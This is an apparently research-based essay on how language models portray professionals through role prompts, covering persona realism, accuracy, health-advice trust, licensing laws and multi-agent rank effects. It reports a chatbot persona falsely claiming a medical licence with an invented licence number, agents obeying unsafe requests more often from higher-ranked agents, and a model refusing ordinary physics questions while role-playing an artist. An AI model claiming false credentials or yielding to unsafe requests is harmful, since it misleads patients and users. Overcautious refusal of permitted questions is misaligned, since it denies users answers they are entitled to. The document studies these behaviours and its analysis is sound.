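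Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, found that adding detail made the portrayals less realistic. They generated about a million personas with six open models, at four levels of detail. The simplest personas contained only census facts such as age, sex, race and state. The second level added model-written attributes such as income and occupation, the third added tastes and political views, and the most detailed personas were free-form descriptions.

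The simulated voters moved further to the left with each addition of detail to their personas. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the most detailed personas and voted as them in the 2024 US presidential election, the Democratic candidate won every state. Personas built only from census data came closest to the real result. The more detailed personas also leaned towards environmentally friendly cars and liberal arts degrees, and preferred *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Their descriptions were more positive too. Prompts that asked for neutrality and fewer stereotypes made no substantial difference.

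The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Bai and colleagues compared one kind of model-written profile with another, and never ran the large simulation with bare census facts. Li and colleagues did, and the bare facts gave more realistic results than the fuller descriptions. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a life story that makes a simulated person more neurotic doesn't necessarily make that person's vote more realistic.

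There is also a reason to expect little from a biography that the model itself invents. If d is a biography, the rules of probability give

P(answer | job title) = Σ P(answer | d) · P(d | job title)

A perfectly consistent model would therefore give the same mix of answers whether or not it wrote the biographies first. Real models are not that consistent, so the extra step can make their answers more or less realistic. But it adds no facts about teachers, so a model with a stereotyped picture of a teacher will probably write stereotyped biographies.

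Even invented detail can make one persona's answers distinguishable from another's. Bai and colleagues took five model-written profiles, cut each down to little more than age, gender and occupation, and tested both versions 300 times. Answers from the fuller versions varied less from run to run. When a clustering program sorted the answers, its groups matched the personas with a score of 0.98 for full profiles and 0.73 for short ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For the most similar pair of personas, the scores were 0.92 and 0.08. Different biographies can therefore produce different teachers, though not necessarily in realistic proportions.

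### What an interview adds

Interviews with real people avoid invented detail. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview*, asked 357 students and working adults 32 questions designed to bring out their personalities, such as when they had felt inspired by art. The interviews took about 34 minutes. Seven models then read each transcript and answered a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as the person interviewed.

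The models' trait scores correlated with the people's own at an average of 0.43 to 0.52, depending on the model. In an earlier trial of the interview, doctoral students who rated participants from their transcripts reached 0.36. A correlation of 0.5 still leaves three-quarters of the variance in people's scores unexplained.

Interviews also increased variety. The table compares GPT-4o's average scores with those of a separate sample of 1,559 people. Standard deviations are in brackets. The short personas are a few lines of the kind used to train chatbots.

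| Trait | People | GPT-4o with short personas | GPT-4o with interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.97 (0.76) | 3.63 (0.58) | 3.14 (0.73) |
| Conscientiousness | 3.89 (0.80) | 3.33 (0.53) | 3.47 (0.58) |
| Extraversion | 2.99 (0.85) | 3.44 (0.57) | 2.72 (0.67) |
| Agreeableness | 3.87 (0.69) | 3.39 (0.51) | 3.89 (0.62) |
| Neuroticism | 2.70 (1.02) | 2.99 (0.43) | 3.04 (0.77) |

The standard deviation averaged 0.52 with short personas, 0.67 with interviews and 0.82 among people, so the interviews closed about half the gap. With interviews, it moved closer to the human figure in six of the seven models. The exception was Llama 3 70B, whose short personas were already varied enough.

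The averages did not improve in the same way. GPT-4o's average openness fell to 0.83 points below the human figure, more than a full human standard deviation. In five of the seven models, the averages were further from the human ones with interviews than with short personas, though only slightly in one of the five. The samples may explain part of this, since the people interviewed were on average nine years younger than those in the comparison group. Even so, a richer description can restore variety while leaving or creating a large uniform shift.

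### People who are too consistent

A simulated person can have the right trait scores and still be too consistent. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, gave GPT-4 the Big Five profiles of real people and had it answer as them. Its scores matched theirs very closely, but its answers were more internally consistent and the five traits were more distinct from one another. GPT-4 seems to have left out exceptions such as a conscientious person's messy desk. Its performance also weakened as the roles became more complex, although adding demographic details made the scores better at predicting other facts about the people.

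The interview-based personas had a related fault. Their traits were usually linked to behaviour at work, such as helping colleagues or breaking rules, in the same direction as in people, but often more strongly. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes the same problem within a profession, citing work by Shi and Haupt in which simulated philosophers' answers to different questions correlated too strongly. Knowing a simulated philosopher's view on one question made the others easier to guess than with a real philosopher. Preference training only partly fixed this.

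If every answer followed from the same few traits, each simulated member of a profession would be more like a type. This wouldn't show up in the profession's average, and it might not show up in the spread.

### Matching a particular person

Wigler and colleagues show that a model's writing can preserve much of a detailed profile. Claude Opus 4.6 turned 290 people's answers to a 60-item personality questionnaire and nine other scales into descriptions of about 1,000 words each. GPT-4.1 then used each description to answer a long life-story interview in the first person. Another model read only the story and filled in the original questionnaire. The resulting trait scores had an average correlation of 0.75 with the people's own scores, about 85 percent of the correlation when people retake a similar test.

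Models also rated the stories and recordings of the participants' real conversations on ten features, including warmth, humour and dominance, and the two sets of ratings correlated on nine. Some of that agreement may be because the descriptions included biographical facts taken from those conversations.

This is good evidence that a model can express a personality described to it in detail. However, the description already contained the answers that the final model had to recover. A developer who writes "You are a nurse" has no such answers to give, and the experiment can't show whether the model would invent a realistic set.

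Ahn and colleagues gave models the harder task of predicting answers that were not in the description. In their main test, GPT-4.1 predicted how 1,728 people would answer 133 questions from 18 studies. The researchers subtracted the average human answer to each question before scoring the predictions, because otherwise a model could do well just by predicting the typical answer.

With an empty persona, the model's predictions explained 0.10 percent of the remaining variance. Demographic details raised this to 2.19 percent, and a full record of each person's earlier survey answers, including psychological measures, raised it to 4.44 percent. Newer models given the full record explained less, between 2.19 and 3.44 percent. The explained variance fell almost to zero when the researchers assigned the predictions to the wrong people, which shows that the extra information did help. But in all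 four datasets they examined, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model.

People's inconsistency is not the main reason. In one dataset, 2,058 people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues divided the variance left after removing each question's average:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| A person's tendency to answer higher or lower on all questions | 6.4% |
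| A person's lasting reactions to particular questions | 54.8% |
| Changes from one occasion to the other | 38.8% |

The model recovered about 10 percent of the lasting reactions to particular questions, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58 percent. A general description gives little information about such reactions unless it covers the topic. The model did much better on questions about support for policies, perhaps because the descriptions contained more information relevant to those questions.

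GPT-4.1 may also have failed to use information in the records. A simple regression using the same records explained 9.00 percent of the variance in the main test, twice as much as GPT-4.1 did. However, the regression had an advantage because it was trained on other people's answers to the same questions, while GPT-4.1 saw nobody's answers to them.

This is consistent with the correlations of about 0.5 from the interviews. Wang, Zou and colleagues predicted trait scores, each an average of 12 answers, from interviews about those same traits. Averaging cancels out many of a person's reactions to single questions, and Ahn and colleagues tried to predict those reactions. An interview can therefore give a fair idea of how outgoing a teacher is without revealing how that teacher feels about homework.

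### Virtual chief executives

In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) used interviews, news articles and annual reports to build personas of 25 real chief executives of drug and biotechnology companies. A text-analysis program scored each executive's language on five moral concerns, such as avoiding harm and respecting authority. The researchers then gave an OpenAI model four kinds of description and had each persona fill in a questionnaire on the same five concerns. The table shows how well the personas' answers correlated with the scores from the executives' language.

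| Description | Harm | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, education and career | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| The executive's own texts | −0.31 | 0.24 | 0.35 | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Moral scores and demographics | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Moral scores and texts | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.38 | −0.23 | 0.58 |

The moral scores alone gave the closest match, and adding the executives' own texts made it worse, so a fuller description is evidently not always better. But the comparison favours the moral scores, because the model was tested against the numbers in its prompt. None of the executives filled in the questionnaire, so the study can't show which persona was most like the real person.

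Garzon-Vico and colleagues then built 181 virtual executives from moral scores and compared them with 307 ordinary participants in an earlier experiment. Both groups judged whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several others. People who were more concerned about harm tended to be less willing to accept the killing (a correlation of −0.21). Among the virtual executives, the correlation was about zero.

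Garzon-Vico and colleagues see this as a realistic "CEO flavor", since executives may reason in a more detached way. It could equally be a failure of the model, or a stereotype of the cold executive. We would need answers from real chief executives to tell which is right, and the human group included none. The study by Graham and colleagues is a better guide, because real finance chiefs had answered the same survey as the simulated ones. The simulated chiefs' answers varied nearly as much as the real chiefs' only when the prompt included a person's own earlier answers.

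### Changing the training or the sampling

Developers can also train a model further on people's answers. This can make its simulated people differ from one another about as much as real people do, but it can also make its predictions less accurate. Ahn and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers raised the spread of its predictions in new studies from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread. But the average error in its predicted mean for each question rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the share of variance it recovered from people's reactions to particular questions fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percent.

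Training also carried over poorly to new topics. A smaller model trained on answers from 170 social-science experiments explained 7.57 percent of the variation between people in those experiments, but only 0.73 percent in 40 others. GPT-4o mini, without that training, explained 1.77 percent in the same 40. A model trained on surveys of nurses might therefore describe nurses well on the topics in those surveys and poorly on others.

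Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, takes much less work. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that temperature affected the variance of models' Big Five scores but left the averages largely unchanged. More randomness makes a simulated teacher less predictable, but it doesn't reproduce the differences between one teacher and another. It also can't correct a shift that affects all the simulated teachers equally.

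A more promising approach is to ask the model what percentage of teachers would choose each rating and use those percentages directly, instead of asking it to answer as one teacher. Both Ahn and colleagues and *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* cite evidence that models describe a group's answers better than they simulate its members. This removes the need to choose a typical teacher, but the percentages will still be wrong if the model's picture of the profession is distorted.

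Percentages for separate questions don't add up to people, however. Suppose a trait score averages 12 answers, each with a standard deviation of 1.2, and that among real teachers these answers correlate at 0.3 on average. The standard deviation of the trait score is then

1.2 × √((1 + 11 × 0.3) / 12) ≈ 0.72

If a researcher simulates teachers by drawing each answer separately from perfectly accurate percentages, the correlation between answers is zero and the standard deviation falls to 1.2 / √12, or about 0.35. This halves the spread, even though the answers to each question have the right distribution. The same loss can occur when a model answers each statement in a separate chat, with nothing to tie the answers to one teacher.

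Restoring the spread requires data on how people's answers correlate, and a researcher who has that data may gain little from a language model. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* cites a 2026 comparison by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė in which a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method for linking separate distributions, matched the best simulated respondents without using a language model.

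## What follows for assistants and simulations that play professional roles?

How much harm a caricature does depends on what the persona is for. A hospital might use a simulated nurse to advise patients, to predict how its own nurses would react to a new rota, or to give students someone to practise with. The adviser should give correct advice, even where real nurses often get things wrong. The simulation of the staff should reproduce their mistakes and disagreements. The practice partner should be as difficult as the people students will meet later.

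### Does the role bring the knowledge?

At best, a role prompt leads a model to make better use of what it already knows. Someone who tells a model to be a cardiologist presumably wants a cardiologist's knowledge, but the prompt doesn't teach the model any cardiology.

In an early test, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) added 162 roles, 112 of them occupations, to 2,410 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. No role significantly improved accuracy compared with asking the question without a role, and some lowered it. Picking the best role for each question after seeing the results raised accuracy considerably, but methods for choosing it in advance often did no better than chance. We would expect this if roles mostly add noise, since 162 attempts at a four-option question will usually include a correct answer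 by chance.

A role that doesn't suit the question can make a model much less accurate. In Kang, Yu and Kim's *Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA* (2025), GPT-3.5 got 54 percent of college physics questions right without a role and 28 percent as an artist, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Most of the drop came from refusals. As an artist, the model declined to answer 40 percent of the questions, sometimes explaining that its expertise was in creativity, and got about 47 percent of the rest right. A real artist taking a multiple-choice test would probably just pick an option, so the persona seems to exaggerate an artist's ignorance. Llama 3 8B rarely refused as an artist and lost only 4 points. Matching roles helped GPT-3.5 a little in chemistry and biology, but as a physicist it did 4 points worse at physics than with no role.

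Expert roles did better in later tests on more models. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 percent of tasks. But irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, sometimes lowered performance by almost 30 percentage points.

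*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* reports that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6 percent without a role to 68.0 percent with a very short expert description and 66.3 percent with a long one. Longer descriptions also improved tone, format and the refusal of unsafe requests the most. A developer who adds detail to make an adviser sound more professional may therefore make it less accurate.

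Specialist roles have done better in medicine. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,269 descriptions of epileptic seizures and asked which of seven brain regions each seizure came from. Compared with "AI assistant", the role of "expert epileptologist" improved the performance of two older models, GPT-4 by 13.68 percent and Mixtral by 4.47 percent. It also raised their confidence by 9 and 8 percent respectively. Confidence here means how strongly a model's probabilities favoured one region, which can rise without good reason. Clinicians who checked a sample of answers found that some correct ones rested on invented knowledge. Only 19 percent of Mixtral's citations were accurate, compared with 76 percent of GPT-4's.

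Whether a medical role helps can also depend on the patient. In *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), five medical models decided whether patients should stay home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. Playing an emergency doctor or nurse raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points for emergency patients, but lowered it by about 10 points in primary care.

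A model told to play an emergency doctor may exaggerate the role by choosing "emergency" too often. Suppose that 80 percent of patients in one group need emergency care and 20 percent in another. Choosing "emergency" more often would make the model more accurate in the first group and less accurate in the second, without making it any better at telling the patients apart. If a test included only emergency patients, this exaggeration would look like expertise.

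### How a professional manner can mislead

A role prompt can make an answer sound more expert without making it more accurate. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions with and without expert roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt had produced them.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity |
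|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.896 |
| General expert, such as "You are an expert economist" | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.716 |
| Detailed role selected to fit the question | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.550 |

The detailed roles produced longer answers with more caveats and specialist terms. Judge models tend to give longer answers higher scores, so even the measured gain in depth may partly reflect length.

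A human professional's manner can show how sure they are. In Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support*, the medical researcher Mahmud Omar says that "a doctor who's unsure will pause, hedge, order another test", and that language models fail differently. A persona that copies a doctor's fluency but not the hesitation removes a cue that patients rely on, and patients may not notice. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* describes research in which people trusted inaccurate AI answers as much as doctors' answers and were inclined to follow them.

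It is less certain that a confident tone is to blame. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about common health problems. People generally considered the chatbot confident even when its wording was tentative, and tone had little influence on their reactions. Accuracy mattered much more, but 36 percent accepted wrong advice about a headache with visual disturbance, and 27 percent did so for chest pain. The replies differed in accuracy, tone and disclaimers at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of tone. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, cite earlier experiments in which assertive wording did affect how often people thought a model was wrong.

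The job title itself may have only a small effect on how people judge advice. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* reports an experiment in which people judged advice that supposedly came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. In one part of the experiment, the source accounted for about 3 percent of the variance in how credible the advice seemed, and 1 percent in whether people thought someone should follow it. Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, reports that the nature of the advice often mattered more than its source. If so, the greater risk is that a role prompt makes the advice itself sound better than it is.

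An official role can also make people more careful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbots with ASHAs, who are community health workers in India. Even in clear-cut cases, the workers often accepted incorrect answers. They were best at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice when the chatbot presented itself as the health department's, partly because its interface slowed them down.

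### When users want the stock figure

A recognisable type serves some users better than a realistic individual. A patient who meets a courteous, orderly doctor knows at once what sort of help to expect. Real doctors can be tired, abrupt or distracted, but a health service has no reason to reproduce that in an assistant. In a game or a comic sketch, the exaggeration may be the purpose of the role.

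Some evidence suggests that people like such figures. *A randomized factorial experiment* compared versions of a breast cancer screening chatbot for Black women that spoke as a doctor or a cancer survivor, either politely or directly. Participants rated the polite doctor highest for trust and intention to use the chatbot, and often described it as warm, caring or friendly. Several of those who saw the survivor, the more personal character, worried that the persona was targeting or manipulating them.

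Preferences vary with the user and the task. Degachi and colleagues describe a study in which younger people bonded more with expert-like health agents and older people with peer-like ones. Xiao and colleagues found that detailed expert roles scored slightly higher than no role on requests for advice (4.403 against 4.376), but lower on requests for explanations (4.319 against 4.435). Someone who asks how interest rates reduce inflation probably doesn't need an answer in an economist's manner.

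A developer can often give a model a professional's manner without having it claim to be one. For example, the developer can instruct it to ask about symptoms first, explain risks calmly and avoid jargon, which are things people like about a good doctor. It is also easier to check whether a model follows these instructions than whether it fits a job title.

### What the law forbids

Laws on AI and the professions mostly concern false credentials and unlicensed practice, not exaggerated personalities. In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. The state can impose penalties of up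 to $10,000 per violation.

California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, forbids developers and deployers of AI to use terms, letters or phrases that falsely imply that a licensed human is providing health care or advice. The ban covers both what the system does and how a company advertises it, and the boards that license health professionals can enforce it. A chatbot called "Dr" that gives medical advice therefore clearly risks breaking the law, even if its advice is sound.

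A later case shows how a persona can create this problem in conversation. According to ICT&Health's *The psychology of trust in health chatbots*, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot platform Character.AI, in May 2026. State investigators said a persona named "Emilie" gave medical advice while claiming to have a medical degree, seven years of clinical experience and an active Pennsylvania licence, and supplied a made-up licence number.

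A model that plays a doctor consistently may well claim to be licensed when a user asks, because a real doctor would. Greater realism therefore makes the legal problem worse. A developer should instruct the model to step out of character when asked about its identity or qualifications, and check that it still does so late in a long conversation.

### Agents with ranks

Developers also give job titles to AI agents that work in teams to discuss a problem or divide up a task. A simulated finance chief and a simulated engineer are useful together only if their jobs change what they recommend. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) points out that role-play benchmarks mostly test whether each character stays consistent, not whether different roles lead to different advice.

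Job titles can also lead models to act according to rank. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) set up conversations between 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. In one experiment, an agent tried to change the other's mind. In another, it made an unsafe request that the other should have refused. The table shows how often agents gave in to lower-ranked and higher-ranked speakers.

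| Model | Persuaded by lower rank | Persuaded by higher rank | Obeyed unsafe request from lower rank | Obeyed unsafe request from higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5, told to show no such effect | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

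Every model deferred more to the higher rank, but the differences were only a few points. GPT-5 judged the conversations, and human annotators agreed with it in about four out of five cases. Larger models showed smaller gaps. Preference tuning made no significant difference, so Vijjini and colleagues think the deference comes mainly from earlier training and the conversation itself.

In the last row, GPT-5 stopped responding to rank, but it also became almost impossible to persuade, whoever was speaking. That resistance is welcome when the request is unsafe, but a simulated doctor who never listens to a nurse's correct objection would be dangerous in a different way.

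People defer to authority too, so the effect isn't necessarily a caricature. Vijjini and colleagues did not run the same conversations with real principals and teachers, so we can't tell whether the models defer too much or too little. The models seemed to understate hierarchy in one respect. People of lower status tend to adapt their speaking style to those above them, but most of the models adapted about equally in both directions.

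The kind of authority may also matter. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents discuss which of two texts was better. One agent was labelled "General Public" and the other had a label such as "Judge", "Leader" or "Expert". In one set of GPT-4o discussions, the two agents' agreement rose by an average of 7.2 points for expert roles and 7.5 for roles such as leader and mentor, but only 2.8 for formal offices such as judge. Agreement might rise after any discussion, so the differences between roles are more informative than the rise itself. Choi and colleagues attribute the influence to the authorities keeping to their positions while the "General Public" agent was flexible. A team that includes an "expert" may therefore reach agreement without testing the expert's view.

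A role can also affect how well an agent does an unrelated task. Cao, Sun and Yue (2026), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, tested 23 personas, eight of them defined by what they do. In simulated household tasks, GPT-4o mini did worst as a labourer, DeepSeek V3 improved as a doctor, and Qwen3 235B did best as a student but got worse as a developer. The study's largest drop, 26.2 points, was in a card game, with a persona defined by origin ("from Africa") rather than by a job.

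These results are weak evidence of occupational stereotypes. The jobs that help differ from model to model, and the published household scores are all even numbers, which suggests about 50 tasks per persona. With 50 tasks, a score of 52 percent has a standard error of about 7 points. The persona runs also began with a short exchange that the baseline lacked, so some of the change may come from having any such exchange. But the results are a good reason to test how a decorative job title affects an agent's performance before using one.

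### What a caricature does to research on a workforce

Researchers who simulate a workforce would get some conclusions wrong even if every average were right. Take the question of how much a person's job says about their personality. If occupation accounts for 5 percent of the variance in a trait, the variance between occupations is 0.05 and the variance within them is 0.95. A model that cuts the standard deviation within each occupation to a quarter divides the second figure by 16, so occupation's share becomes

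0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95/16) ≈ 46 percent

If the model also doubles the gaps between occupations, the share rises to 77 percent. The researcher would conclude that people's jobs largely determine their personalities, even though most of the real variation is among people in the same occupation.

When simulated answers vary less than real ones, they also hide dissent. Suppose real nurses' support for a new rota averages 3.5 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and anyone below 3 will resist it. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 20 percent of nurses will resist. If the simulated nurses have the same average but a standard deviation of 0.15, fewer than one in 2,000 will resist, and a hospital relying on the simulation would go ahead expecting almost no opposition.

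Exaggerated gaps would distort advice about careers and teams. In the Estonian survey, a randomly chosen software developer is more extraverted than a randomly chosen sales or marketing manager about one time in four. If a model doubled that gap, the developer would be more extraverted about one time in ten. A career adviser who relied on the model might then steer outgoing people away from programming for no good reason.

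Simulating more people doesn't correct the exaggeration. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of 1,000 simulated nurses has a standard error of only 0.005 points, so it looks precise, but it can still be 0.3 points too high.

A researcher with human data for several professions can correct some of this exaggeration. In the invented example of lawyers, accountants and nurses, the fitted line had a shift of 0.3 and a slope of 2. The model's score for nurses was 0.8 above the human average. Subtracting the shift and dividing by the slope gives (0.8 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.25, close to the true 0.3. The correction works less well for accountants, whose score comes out at 0.1 instead of 0, because it can't remove errors specific to one profession, and it doesn't correct the spread either.

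Studies of how real people react to a simulated professional need the same care. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes an experiment in which a chatbot played a human doctor who consulted an AI system for a second opinion. If the chatbot was more polished or agreeable than most doctors, patients' reactions to it may not carry over to real consultations.

Practice partners raise a similar problem. Rehearsing before simulated justices as cooperative as Gemini's may leave a law student unprepared for a hostile bench, even if the model reproduces the differences between the justices perfectly. A nursing student who always meets the same typical patient will learn to handle only that patient. Some exaggeration might help a beginner notice what to look for, as a simplified diagram does. Testing this requires seeing how students do afterwards with real people,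 because they could rate a rehearsal highly without being better prepared.

### A test before deployment

A developer can test a professional persona without knowing why models exaggerate it, by first choosing the behaviours that matter. For a simulated nurse on an advice line, these might be asking a question before giving advice, recognising an emergency, admitting uncertainty and denying that it holds a licence. A personality questionnaire is a poor substitute for testing these behaviours because its scores predict behaviour badly.

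The next step is to get data from practitioners, ideally by giving them the same cases as the model. Suppose 100 nurses each handle 20 cases, and the percentage of cases in which a nurse asks a question first has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across nurses. The standard error of their average is 15 / √100 = 1.5 points, which is precise enough to reveal any large error in the model's average. Each simulated nurse should also handle 20 cases, because percentages based on so few cases vary by chance alone.

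The developer then runs the cases with the role prompt, with no role, and with at least one other profession. Abdullahi and colleagues set a good example by using two controls, an unmodified prompt and a "helpful assistant" prompt. The invented figures below show how often each respondent asks a question before giving advice.

| Respondent | As a nurse | As a pharmacist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
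| Model with the role prompt | 35% | 15% | 20 points |
| Model without a role | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

The gap between the professions is exactly right, so the model isn't caricaturing them on this behaviour. But both personas ask far too few questions. The run without a role helps to show why, because the total error splits into two parts:

role − practitioners = (role − no role) + (no role − practitioners)

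For nurses, the model's default is 40 points too low, and the role prompt makes up 15 of them, leaving a gap of 25 (−25 = 15 − 40). The gap for pharmacists is also 25, but there the default is 20 points too low and the role prompt lowers it by another 5 (−25 = −5 − 20). Removing the role prompt would therefore make the simulated nurse less accurate and the simulated pharmacist slightly more accurate. A direct instruction to ask questions first would probably help both more, as it did with GPT-4's simulated therapist.

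The standard for passing depends on the use. A simulation needs the right average, gap and spread, so the developer should also compare how much simulated and real nurses differ from one another. An adviser doesn't need to vary as nurses do, and where a question has a correct answer, the developer should compare the persona's answer with that instead of with the average nurse's. Luz de Araujo and colleagues propose three checks for this: an expert role should do at least as well as no role, irrelevant details should make no difference, and more relevant expertise should not make the answers worse. The second check needs care because it uses the worst result among many names and colours, which will look bad by chance even if none of these details matters.

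A developer can test a team of agents by assigning the same argument to the senior role and to the junior role, then checking whether the other agents respond differently. Some arguments should be right and some wrong, so that a team can't pass by ignoring everyone.

The developer should repeat the whole test whenever the underlying model changes, because the same role prompt can produce a different persona with a different model. GPT-4o mini's entrepreneur persona changed noticeably even between two batches of tests.
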